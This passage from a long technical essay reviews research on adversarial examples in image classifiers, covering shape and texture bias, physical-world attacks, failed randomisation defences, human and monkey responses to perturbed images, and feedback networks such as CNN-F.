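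Later networks became more robust to distortion. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers on 17 sets of distorted or otherwise unusual pictures. The best networks beat people on most of the sets. These networks had usually trained on far more pictures than the million or so in ImageNet, in some cases up to a billion. They still made different mistakes from people, although this difference also often shrank with more training data. The comparison somewhat favours the networks, because people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second.

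More data seems able to fix most of the errors classifiers make on noisy and blurred images, but not their vulnerability to adversarial examples. Very large models without adversarial training still fail under standard attacks.

### Recognising an object by its overall shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested people and networks on pictures with conflicting cues, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched one of the two cues, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and an ordinary ResNet-50 about 22%. The researchers proposed that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, which they called the texture hypothesis. When they retrained the same architecture on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object, it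 chose the shape about 81% of the time.

That result is hard to reconcile with the view that texture bias comes from the architecture, which Kayyam (2026) still defends in *CNNs Don't See Shape*. The hypothesis itself may also need correcting. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes 2025 work that revisits the experiment by removing shape, texture or colour from pictures instead of setting them against each other. The convolutional networks relied mostly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and less on texture. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) had reached a similar conclusion in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. Their networks could use short edges and the relations between neighbouring edges, but showed no sensitivity to how these fit together into a whole.

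*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests whether networks can learn the whole arrangement of an image's pieces. It uses pairs of pictures made of the same pieces in different arrangements, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network scores only if it classifies both correctly, which it can't do from the pieces alone. Scores varied widely across the 86 networks tested, and large transformers trained either without labels or on captions, including DINOv2, SigLIP2 and EVA-CLIP, were near the top.

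*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) reports a harder test, in which 50 people and more than 1,000 models had to recognise objects from fragments of their contours. People did well even with few fragments. Most models did barely better than guessing, and only those trained on about 5 billion pictures began to approach human performance. People also recognised objects more easily when the fragments pointed along the outline. Models with the same bias towards directional fragments did better, and the bias grew with the amount of training data.

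A study in *iScience*, which Voss's *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (2026) dates to 17 September 2026, found that the gap between networks and people remains. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. They turned some into solid black silhouettes, some into patches of texture without an outline, and some into a frame filled with many small copies of the object, which kept the details but destroyed the overall form. None of the more than 200 networks reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever the silhouette was the only clue.

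Testing so many designs makes it unlikely that the result is a quirk of one of them. But it doesn't show whether the result comes from the networks' design or their training, because nearly all such networks learn from photographs, in which solid black silhouettes are rare.

A smaller comparison from 2026, *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, also found that people did far better than networks. On pictures with conflicting shape and texture and no shading, people named the shape correctly in 87% of trials, and five leading networks did so in 35%. The researchers told people which cue to use but only recorded what the networks answered. That difference can't explain the whole gap, because the networks' answers matched either the shape or the texture in only 61% of trials.

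Changes in training have narrowed the gap between networks and human vision in related tasks. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reports the first networks to match human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception. These networks had learned from sequences of views of the same scene and information about how the camera moved. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks relied much more on shape when trained on pictures that gained sharpness, colour and contrast as a child's vision does while it develops.

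However, a model can recognize shapes well without being robust. DINOv2 ranks near the top on images with rearranged pieces, but a well-chosen shift of one pixel could change its prediction on more than a third of pictures.

### How errors in noise relate to adversarial examples

For random noise, there is a mathematical link between ordinary errors and adversarial ones. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) set it out in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. As in randomised smoothing, make many copies of one photograph with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and suppose the network mislabels a share μ of them. If all these errors lie beyond a flat boundary, the boundary's L2 distance from the original photograph is

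−σ × Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23, while the noise itself has an L2 length of about 39 on an ImageNet-sized image.

Ford and colleagues used attacks to measure the distances in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and found them close to what the formula predicts. On this account, adversarial examples need no special explanation beyond the errors that networks make in noise. According to the formula, a network would have to mislabel no more than about three noisy copies in ten million to move the boundary out to 0.5, the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10.

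By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, no curved boundary with the same error rate is harder to reach from the noisy copies than a flat one. So a person who resists small changes to noisy pictures must make almost no mistakes on them.

This gives a simple check on defences, because measuring accuracy in noise requires no attack. Ford and colleagues found that several defences with masked gradients hadn't improved accuracy in noise. The check can only count against a defence, because a network can cope well with moderate noise and still be easy to attack, as the figure of three in ten million implies. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already broken made networks considerably more stable under common perturbations.

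The link doesn't extend to every kind of corruption. Ford and colleagues reported that adversarial training and training on noisy pictures both improved accuracy under noise and most kinds of blur but reduced it in fog and at low contrast. In a follow-up, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin and colleagues proposed that both kinds of training teach a network to rely on broad patterns of light and dark, because noise and small adversarial changes mostly disturb fine detail. Fog and low contrast disturb those broad patterns.

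*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) tested a wider set of everyday changes and concluded that robustness to them is independent of adversarial robustness. That seems right as a summary across many kinds of change, since gains on some offset losses on others, but it seems too strong for noise. The conclusion fits rotation best, because adversarial training hardly helped there. Engstrom and colleagues also found that an attacker who could both rotate a picture and change its pixels did more damage than one who could do only one of these.

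### From printed photographs to a turtle

An attacker in the physical world may know everything about the network but can change only the object in front of the camera. Distance, angle, lighting and the camera's processing alter the attacker's pattern before it reaches the network.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed adversarial images on paper, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the photographs to an ImageNet network. When they used the fast gradient sign method with changes of up to 16/255, the network mislabeled about two thirds of the photographs. They also measured the share of successful attacks that stopped working after printing and photographing. This share was higher for attacks with many small steps than for the one-step attack, although the many-step attacks were more effective on the original image files.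 They thought the many-step attacks depended on more delicate patterns.

The phone had photographed the prints from close by and roughly straight on. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* that a car's camera captures a stop sign from many distances and angles as the car approaches. They printed adversarially altered signs and filmed them from a moving platform, and a detector recognised the signs in most frames. Each pattern seemed to work only over a narrow range of distances. They thought adversarial examples might be of marginal practical interest unless someone could make a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions.

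Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues answered within months, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). An ordinary attack looks for the picture x′ that best fools the network as it stands. Theirs looks for the x′ that does best on average over a whole range of transformations t, such as rotations, distances, lighting and backgrounds:

maximise over x′: the average over t of [ log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ × the visible difference between t(x′) and t(x) ].

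P is the probability the network assigns to the attacker's target label, and λ sets the weight on how visible the change is. At each step the attacker draws a few dozen random transformations, computes the gradient through each, and moves x′ a small step along the average gradient. This method is called expectation over transformation.

A simple example shows why the averaging works. Suppose a linear classifier responds equally to a fine pattern, whose signs alternate at every pixel along a row, and a broad pattern, whose signs alternate every eight pixels. Moving the camera by one pixel reverses every sign in the fine pattern, which reverses its effect, so the average over the two positions is zero. The same move changes only one sign in eight in the broad pattern and leaves three quarters of its effect. An attacker who optimises for both positions will therefore choose the broad pattern,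 although either would work equally well for a single position.

Athalye and colleagues attacked solid objects by optimising the surface colours of 3D models, using renderings from random viewpoints. They 3D-printed a turtle in these colours and photographed it 100 times from different angles. An ImageNet network classified it as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in two. The network classified a printed baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs.

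For classifiers, the turtle thus counters Lu and colleagues' argument. However, its markings are easy to see and larger than the usual budgets allow, even if nobody would mistake it for a rifle. Such results show that adversarial patterns can survive real viewing, but they do not show that the faintest ones can.

The question took longer to settle for road signs. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier labelled it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving car. Lu and colleagues replied the same year that the classifier had received pictures already cropped to the sign and resized, which removes most of the variation caused by distance. Two standard detectors, which have to find the sign in the whole scene, still recognised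 it. In 2018 other researchers used expectation over transformation to design printed stop signs that fooled one of those detectors. The early attacks had worked only over a narrow range of distances because of how researchers made them, so that limit offered no lasting protection.

### Why random transformations failed as a defence

If a change of angle can spoil an attack, deliberately altering images in similar ways might protect a classifier. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) proposed resizing each picture to a random size and padding it with a random border before classifying it. The attacker can't know which size and border the defence will use, so an attack tailored to one choice usually fails on the next.

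But the attacker only needs to know the range of possible choices. A fixed picture succeeds if the network mislabels it under most of them, and expectation over transformation searches for such a picture. The defence's random choices were in effect the same problem as a moving camera. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, averaged the gradient over 30 random draws per step and reduced the defended network's accuracy on ImageNet to zero, with a budget of 8/255. Earlier tests had made the network look robust because the gradient from a single draw points in a direction that works only for that draw, which is another form of gradient masking.

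Randomised smoothing also changes its input at random, but it comes with a proof of robustness because it adds strong noise to every pixel. The noise masks faint patterns, which limits how far any small perturbation can move the network's average answer. Resizing a picture slightly leaves intact the patterns that the network responds to, so a small perturbation can still move the average a long way.

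### Physical attacks on whole systems

More recent physical attacks often target something other than the label. Researchers at the University of Florida, for example, used striped patterns to mislead networks that estimate how far away objects are. This confirms that a printed pattern can corrupt a vision system's output in the real world, but it doesn't measure how easily a classifier mislabels an object.

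The more informative recent work on classifiers and detectors tests products that people can buy. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Ningfei Wang and colleagues tried published attacks on the sign recognition in commercial cars. Some succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system, but most did much worse than their original tests on academic models had suggested.

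Part of the reason was that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a stop sign from such a system, an attack has to work in every frame. An attack with an independent 95% chance of working in each frame would hide the sign through 30 frames only about 21% of the time. The same memory makes it easier to plant a sign that isn't there, because a single false detection may be enough.

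## Human and monkey vision under the same attacks

Until 2018, researchers widely assumed that adversarial examples had no effect on people, but nobody had tested this thoroughly. Experimenters can't compute a brain's gradients, so they have to attack a network and show people the altered pictures. Their results therefore depend on how closely that network resembles human vision.

### Very short glimpses

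Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten ordinary ImageNet networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system too. They gave each network an extra layer that blurs the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does, so that the attack would not rely on detail people can't see. They designed the attack to make the networks confuse cats with dogs, spiders with snakes, or broccoli with cabbage. It changed pixel values by up to 32/255, eight times the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255.

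The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a mask, a rapid series of random high-contrast patterns that interrupts the brain's processing of the picture. The participants then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

A strong perturbation might cause mistakes just by making a picture harder to see. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size and texture but destroys its alignment with the picture. The upright perturbations fooled two networks between 57% and 89% of the time, though neither had been used to design them. The flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the same networks' answers.

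People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They pointed out that an upright perturbation might cover the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while a flipped one might miss them.

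Another part of the 2018 experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers altered a picture of something unrelated, such as an aeroplane, by up to 40 levels towards either "cat" or "dog". Both answers were wrong, so hiding details could not favour either. Participants still chose the attacker's answer more often than chance in all three groups of pictures, and most often for spiders and snakes. The perturbations therefore carried some information that people can use. But the effect was small for such a large change, and the conditions were designed to make people err.

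### Smaller changes without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues looked for the same influence with changes of 2 to 16 levels and no time limit. People can ordinarily recognize what is in a photograph, which hides any faint effect of the perturbation. The researchers therefore showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Because both versions came from the same photograph, its content gave people no reason to prefer either one.

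They ran the comparison in three ways, each with about 390 people:

- One version of a cat photograph made networks more confident that it showed a cat, and the other made them less confident. People might have been choosing the sharper picture.
- One version of another photograph had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation mirrored left to right. People might have been choosing the more visibly distorted picture.
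- One version had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", for example, and the question alternated between the two classes. A general preference for one of the pictures can't explain the results here, because people's choices changed with the question.

The last version is the most convincing, although people had to answer odd questions, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat. In all three versions, people chose the networks' answer more often than the 50% expected by chance, with rates that averaged between 53% and 57%. The bias grew with the size of the change.

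Even a change of 2 levels had a detectable effect. In the last version, people agreed with the attack on 52% of trials at that level, while a network that the researchers hadn't used to design the attack agreed on 85.3%. When people had to say what was in a single altered picture, they made few errors even at 16 levels. So people and networks share some sensitivity to these patterns, but the patterns hardly ever change what people think they see.

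When people compared a picture perturbed using a transformer with one perturbed using a convolutional network, they chose the transformer's picture as closer to the target class 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people tended to choose the picture whose perturbation contained stronger edges. This fits the evidence that people recognise objects largely by their shape.

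### Guessing what a network would answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people pictures that networks had confidently misclassified, many of them abstract patterns or coloured static, and asked them to guess the network's label. In the first experiment, people chose between the network's label and a random alternative, and they picked the network's label 74% of the time. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants still did better than chance. Results were similar when the researchers asked "What is this?" instead.

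Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed that these figures exaggerate the agreement. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a participant who guesses at random matches the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those with exactly one. By this rule, about 45% of participants guessing at random would be counted as agreeing. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of pictures, compared with 2% by chance, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half of them.

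Much of the remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses. A network classified one picture containing a bright orange curve as a volcano, and people could sensibly guess "volcano" when the other options were random. Dujmović and colleagues instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, which also fit the curve. With such alternatives for ten pictures, agreement fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, where chance was 25%. Agreement was at chance for a new set of static-like pictures designed to fool two ImageNet networks. Pictures that fooled at least nine of ten networks produced no more agreement when the alternatives were plausible.

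These experiments provide little evidence about how easily small changes fool people, since most of the pictures didn't start as recognisable photographs. Zhou and Firestone noted that a person can think a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, whereas a classifier must pick a label either way. People in a multiple-choice experiment must also pick a label, so they may be choosing what the picture resembles rather than mistaking it for that object.

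They also suggested that people may miss the faintest perturbations because of the limits of their eyesight, not because they recognise objects differently. Some published perturbations are too small to change any pixel on an ordinary screen. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because networks also make mistakes that depend on patterns people can see but ignore.

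### Attacks designed with robustified networks

All these attacks came from networks with ordinary training. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used robustified networks instead and got much larger effects. They compared four versions of ResNet-50, a feed-forward architecture. One had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

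The researchers attacked photographs of nine kinds of animal with PGD, to make the network give either any wrong answer or a particular one. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds without a visual mask, and asked them to choose among the nine animals. They occasionally showed a plain circle or triangle to estimate how often each person pressed a button at random, and corrected for it.

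When people saw images attacked with an L2 budget of 30, using the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Attacks of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect. On other photographs from the internet and social media, people chose the target 55% of the time.

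These results are strong evidence against the view that people are robust because their brains have feedback and networks don't. The ordinary and robustified networks have the same feedback-free architecture and differ only in their training, yet that difference determined whether attacks generated from them worked on people.

#### How big is a budget of 30?

These pictures have 150,528 values each, so a change with an L2 length of 30 typically shifts each value by about 20 of 255 levels. That length is about five times the maximum possible under the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 per value, and ten times the limit on changes used to train the network that generated the attacks.

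The change is still much smaller than the typical distance between two photographs, which is about 130. Gaziv and colleagues estimated that people's answers are stable under random changes up to a length of 30. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, within the same size limit, didn't make people choose the target either. So the size of the change alone doesn't explain the result.

Blending uses the budget poorly because it spreads a faint image of the new animal over the whole picture. An attacker can do better by replacing one part completely and leaving the rest alone. If two photographs are 130 apart and differ about equally everywhere, replacing a share s of the area gives a change of length 130 × √s. A length of 30 is enough to replace about 5% of the picture, a patch of 52 by 52 pixels, which has room for a small but recognisable animal. Guo and colleagues cite Tramèr and colleagues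 as showing that, with a budget above 20, an attacker can fool people by pasting in an object, without using any model of vision.

#### Were people fooled, or had the picture changed?

If an attack really turns a dog into a cat, a viewer who answers "cat" is right. Elsayed and colleagues argued that their perturbations hadn't changed the true class, because people with enough time could still see the original animal. That argument doesn't apply when people with enough time also change their answer.

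Whether the attacks fooled people depends on how we define success. Judged by the original photograph's label, people were fooled about 90% of the time. If the new label must be wrong for the altered picture, it is unclear whether anyone was fooled, because we usually rely on people to decide what a picture shows. The multiple-choice task makes this harder to settle, because someone who saw a dog with a cat's face painted into its fur could not report that.

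People don't always agree on the label either. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human*, generated pictures of digits that lie on networks' boundaries between two classes. The 246 participants gave 116,715 answers and were divided on more than half of the pictures. The researchers also tuned networks to individual participants and used them to generate digits that pairs of people would read differently. The results show that near a boundary there may be no single human answer for a network to match, but they don't measure robustness, because the pictures aren't small alterations of clear ones.

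Whichever definition we choose, the result means that human vision can't justify the common requirement that a classifier keep its label under every change of 20 levels per value, because people don't always keep theirs. A network that changes its answer when most people do, and to the same answer, may be doing exactly what we want.

### Neurons in the monkey's visual cortex

Recordings from single sites in the brain avoid the problem of the correct label because they measure how much a response changes, not whether it is right. Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, each a small group of neurons around one electrode. For each site, they measured the largest change in response they could cause within a given budget. They divided this change by the standard deviation of the site's responses to unaltered pictures to compare neurons with the units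 of a network.

The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in the corresponding layer of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two robustified networks. Since the attacks on the neurons relied on an imperfect model, the neurons' true sensitivity could be higher.

Even a change with an L2 length of 1, less than it takes to turn one black pixel white, had a measurable effect. At that size, 50 people comparing the altered pictures with the originals spotted the difference 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A length of about 4 was enough to make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally responded to its most preferred one. At a length of 10, sites responded more strongly than they did to any natural category, but the pictures usually didn't look like the preferred category.

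Guo and colleagues called it an apparent paradox that perception seems so robust when its basic units are so sensitive. They suggested that perception may be less robust than it seems, or that the brain may correct errors across many neurons or at a later stage.

In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) replied that there is no paradox if many neurons represent an object's category together. Suppose a decision depends on the average response of 1,000 independent sites, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average then has a standard deviation of about 0.03. An attack that moves only one site, by 3, shifts the average by 0.003, about a tenth of its standard deviation, so it hardly affects the decision.

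Lonnqvist and colleagues also noted that robust neurons don't guarantee a robust system. In the same example, an attack that moves every site by just 0.1 shifts the average by three of its standard deviations. This is the problem of many weak clues again, with neurons in place of pixels. We therefore can't infer from the experiment with single sites whether the monkey's perception is robust or fragile.

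#### Moving several sites at once

More recently, researchers have begun to control groups of neurons. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from about ten sites at a time in three monkeys. They fitted a robustified network to the responses on one day and used it overnight to design altered pictures for the next. They aimed to push the group's activity in a chosen direction, for example by raising activity at three sites and leaving the others unchanged.

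The altered pictures moved activity in the chosen direction by 2.7 standard deviations on average, about two and a half times the unintended change. The method also worked when the monkeys saw sequences of crops from one scene, each shown for about 180 milliseconds to imitate eye movements. People could barely perceive the changes.

This weakens the idea that only isolated neurons are easy to disturb. But the study didn't test whether the monkeys saw anything different, and ten sites are a tiny sample of a region with about 10 million neurons. The researchers suggest that many patterns of IT activity may correspond to the same perception. If so, an attacker could change the activity a lot without changing what the animal sees.

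Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, came closer to testing a decision. They recorded from face-selective neurons in two monkeys and trained a simple classifier on the responses to distinguish human faces from monkey faces. It was about 98% accurate on unaltered pictures. They then tried several methods of altering human faces so that the classifier would label them as monkey faces. The best method succeeded on only 21% of faces, even with a typical change of 28 levels per pixel. Attacks designed for a group of 14 ordinary networks had essentially no effect.

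The combined response of these neurons was much harder to fool than the single sites in Guo and colleagues' experiment. Part of the difference may come from the models used to design the attacks. Yuan and colleagues fitted an ordinary network to the neurons, whereas Guo and colleagues used one that had been made robust and refitted it every day.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, fitted 14 ordinary networks to brain scans of people looking at photographs. The models predicted responses about equally well, but imperceptible changes to a picture could push their predictions far outside the normal range, and changes that affected one model often had no effect on another. Models built on robustified networks were much more stable, and perturbations designed for them also affected other models. The perturbed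 pictures were tested only on models, not on brains. But if ordinary networks differ in which small changes affect them, an attack designed with one of them is unlikely to find the changes that affect a monkey.

### Comparing the budgets

Yuan and colleagues tested people and networks on the same tasks, with faces and with random patterns altered to look like human faces. People saw each picture for 1.5 seconds without a mask. The table shows the change per pixel needed for an attack to succeed half the time, using the most effective method against people and gradient-based attacks against networks. The figures are square roots of the published mean squared changes.

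| Alteration | People | Ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 27 levels | 1.4 levels |
| Monkey face to human face | 23 levels | 2.1 levels |
| Random pattern to human face | 8 levels | 73 levels |

Yuan and colleagues report that the networks' threshold was over 100 times lower than people's on the first two tasks. That ratio compares squared changes, so in the units used for budgets, people withstood changes about 11 to 19 times as large. The last row shows the opposite result, but the comparison isn't fair. People readily see faces in random patterns and only had to say whether there was one, while the networks had to prefer "human face" to 1,000 other labels. The gradient attack also missed smaller changes that would have worked, such as pasting in a face.

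Such comparisons are difficult mainly because networks face white-box attacks, while people face attacks designed for a different target. Yuan and colleagues said that their ratio was probably an overestimate for this reason. Testing both on transferred attacks makes the comparison fairer. In their 2023 study, Gaziv and colleagues attacked one robustified network and tested the resulting images on people and on a second network with the same architecture and training but different random starting weights. The changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as the second network.

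Even that comparison favours people, because the second network closely resembles the one the researchers attacked, while a human brain does not. People's real advantage over such a network could be smaller than a factor of two, or there could be none. For the same reason, Gaziv and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on human sensitivity.

The monkey experiments suggest how much a better model can add. At an L2 length of 1, Guo and colleagues' effect grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days of recording, as they collected more responses and refitted the model. In the 2025 study, Gaziv and colleagues replaced the monkey with simulated neurons taken from their own network, so they knew the true model in advance. They then fitted a model to these neurons' responses and used it to design attacks. Even with a very large set of pictures, the attacks were five times less precise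 than the fitted model predicted.

A person's measured robustness is therefore an upper bound on their true robustness, as robust accuracy is for a network, but a much looser one. The experiments confirm that people hardly share the weaknesses of ordinary networks, but it is still unknown whether people have serious weaknesses of their own at equally small perturbation budgets.

Wichmann and Geirhos's test with the bananas and the crocodile limits the change to 1% of the range, about 2.5 levels per value, or an L2 length of at most 3.9 for a picture of this size. Gaziv and colleagues allowed a length of 30, nearly eight times as long. The only result with people within the limit is Veerabadran and colleagues' 52% at 2 levels, which concerns a slight preference between two pictures. But attacks have improved quickly. In 2018, a change of 32 levels raised the error rate of hurried viewers by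 a few points, and by 2023 a typical change of 20 levels altered nine answers in ten.

### What viewing time shows about feedback

The claim that feedback protects people came from comparing hurried and unhurried viewers. Elsayed and colleagues had little evidence about unhurried viewers in their 2018 study. They invited readers to look at the pictures themselves and asked 13 people about one picture of a spider that hurried viewers often mistook for a snake.

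Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat and dog task online with about 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. This difference of 4.6 points is within the 4 to 9 points found for hurried viewers. The comparison is rough because the two groups worked under different conditions and the hurried group also judged other pictures, but it gives no sign that extra time removes the effect of the attack. Veerabadran and colleagues suspected that the perturbations cause some of the effect by hiding important details, which more time can't restore.

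In Gaziv and colleagues' 2023 experiments, showing the pictures for anywhere from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. Even with feedback and up to 800 milliseconds to look, people were still vulnerable to attacks designed on a feed-forward network. The experiments don't compare vision with and without feedback, because even the shortest presentation probably allowed some. The pictures weren't masked, so the brain could go on processing them after they disappeared.

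Elsayed and colleagues' second explanation was that people remain vulnerable even when they have time to look, but not to attacks designed on feed-forward networks. It now looks plausible that they remain vulnerable, but the explanation looks wrong about feed-forward networks, because attacks designed on them do transfer to people if the networks are first made robust.

A defender of feedback can reply that a budget of 30 changes what the picture shows, so further processing shouldn't restore the original label. The experiment then doesn't test whether feedback protects people from fainter changes. This objection is fair, but it also means that the experiment doesn't support the claim that feedback protects people.

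The timing of neural responses provides a more direct test. If feedback corrects errors that an attack causes in the first sweep of signals through the visual system, the earliest responses in IT cortex should look wrong and the later ones right. Yuan and colleagues tested this with the attacks designed for ordinary networks and found no consistent evidence that the attacks worked better early in the response. Whatever protected these neurons seemed to be in place from the start of the response. It could come from how the brain learned, or from processing in the eye and the early visual areas. The finding covers only face-selective neurons in two monkeys, and a brief error might have been too weak to detect.

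A better test would use a small budget, such as 2 to 4 levels, and an attack designed with the best available model of human vision. The same people would see the altered pictures with and without a mask. If feedback protects them, the attack should succeed far more often when the mask interrupts that feedback.

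## Whether feedback and other biological mechanisms make networks robust

Experimenters can't remove the feedback from a person's brain, so several groups have built networks with and without feedback and attacked each using its own gradients. Others have built networks that imitate the eye or the early visual cortex.

Such a result should pass three tests. First, the attack should take the new mechanism into account, because the mechanism might only mask the gradient. Second, the researchers should compare their network with a feed-forward network that uses as much computing, since running almost any network five times and averaging the answers can help. Third, the gain should exceed that of adversarial training, or at least add to it. None of these groups' results passes all three tests.

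### Late answers in the monkey's visual cortex

Several of the groups cite an experiment that neuroscientists at MIT published in 2019. The researchers first looked for pictures on which primates did better than AlexNet, a feed-forward network from 2012. They used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, many on cluttered backgrounds, partly hidden or seen from odd angles. Monkeys and people saw each picture for 100 milliseconds and then chose between two objects. The monkeys did far better than the network on 266 pictures and about as well as it did on 149 others, which served as controls.

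The researchers then recorded from 424 sites in the IT cortex of two monkeys. They trained simple classifiers on the activity in successive 10-millisecond windows to find when the classifiers could identify the object as reliably as the monkeys did. This took a median of 115 milliseconds for the control pictures and 145 for the hard ones. The neurons started responding to both kinds at the same time, so the eye hadn't delayed the hard ones. The researchers concluded that recurrent circuits were at work during the extra 30 milliseconds.

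These pictures were hard but not adversarial. If a tree hides half of a bear, the viewer has to infer the rest, and further processing may well help with that. An adversarial picture shows the whole bear, so a mechanism that helps with partly hidden objects could be useless against it. Yuan and colleagues looked for early errors in the responses of monkeys' IT cortex to adversarial pictures and found no consistent sign of them.

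The experiment doesn't clearly favour loops over extra layers either. AlexNet and similar networks explained about half of the variation in the first IT responses but less than 20% in the late ones. Much deeper feed-forward networks and shallow recurrent ones both predicted the late responses better, as we would expect if extra layers can replace loops, which is what happens when a recurrent network is unrolled.

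### Networks with feedback

Huang, Gornet and colleagues, in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, presented a network called CNN-F in 2020. It is a practical approximation to analysis by synthesis, and looks for an interpretation that agrees with the picture:

1. The first few layers turn the picture into feature maps, and the remaining layers turn these into class scores, as in any feed-forward network. The network also stores which units switched on and which position had the largest value in each pooling block.
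2. Feedback connections run from the class scores back down. They apply the same filters in reverse, together with the stored pattern of active units, and produce the feature maps that this interpretation predicts.
3. The network moves its feature maps a fraction of the way towards the predicted ones. If a feature has the value 1.0, the prediction is 0.6 and the fraction is a tenth, the new value is 0.96.
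4. The upper layers run again on the adjusted maps and give new scores, and the cycle repeats.

In the later passes, the sign of the feedback signal also determines whether a unit responds to positive or negative input. Training rewards the network for labeling images correctly and for accurately predicting its own features.

CNN-F withstood PGD better than a plain network on small pictures of clothing when neither was trained on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues trained both networks adversarially and attacked them with perturbations of up to 8/255. The gradient-free attack in the table estimates the slope of the loss by querying the network.

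| Attack | Plain network | CNN-F, last pass | CNN-F, average of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| PGD on the first pass | 42.3% | 48.9% | 48.7% |
| PGD through all passes | 42.3% | 49.4% | 55.0% |
| Gradient-free, first pass | 66.6% | 68.8% | 71.6% |
| Gradient-free, all passes | 66.6% | 51.5% | 58.8% |
| Made with the plain network | – | 66.2% | 67.1% |

Measured by its worst result, CNN-F gains 6.6 percentage points over the plain network. This is the most favourable result for feedback because the gain is in addition to that from adversarial training.

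I doubt that the true gain is that large. PGD through all the passes uses the whole network, so it should be the strongest attack, yet it did slightly less damage than PGD on the first pass alone, and clearly less when CNN-F averaged its passes. The gradient-free attack also does suspiciously well on the last pass of CNN-F, where it trails PGD by only two points, compared with 24 on the plain network. Both patterns suggest that feedback partly masks the gradient. Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness of the full attack to the depth of the unrolled network and to its on-off switches, which have no exact gradient.

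The CNN-F paper reported the lowest average accuracy under any single attack, whereas AutoAttack counts a picture as misclassified if any one of its attacks succeeds. CNN-F also used more computation than the network it was compared with, because it ran its upper layers three times and its feedback connections twice for each picture. In the same year, a larger feed-forward network trained on extra pictures reached 65.87% robust accuracy on RobustBench.

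#### Feedback and noise

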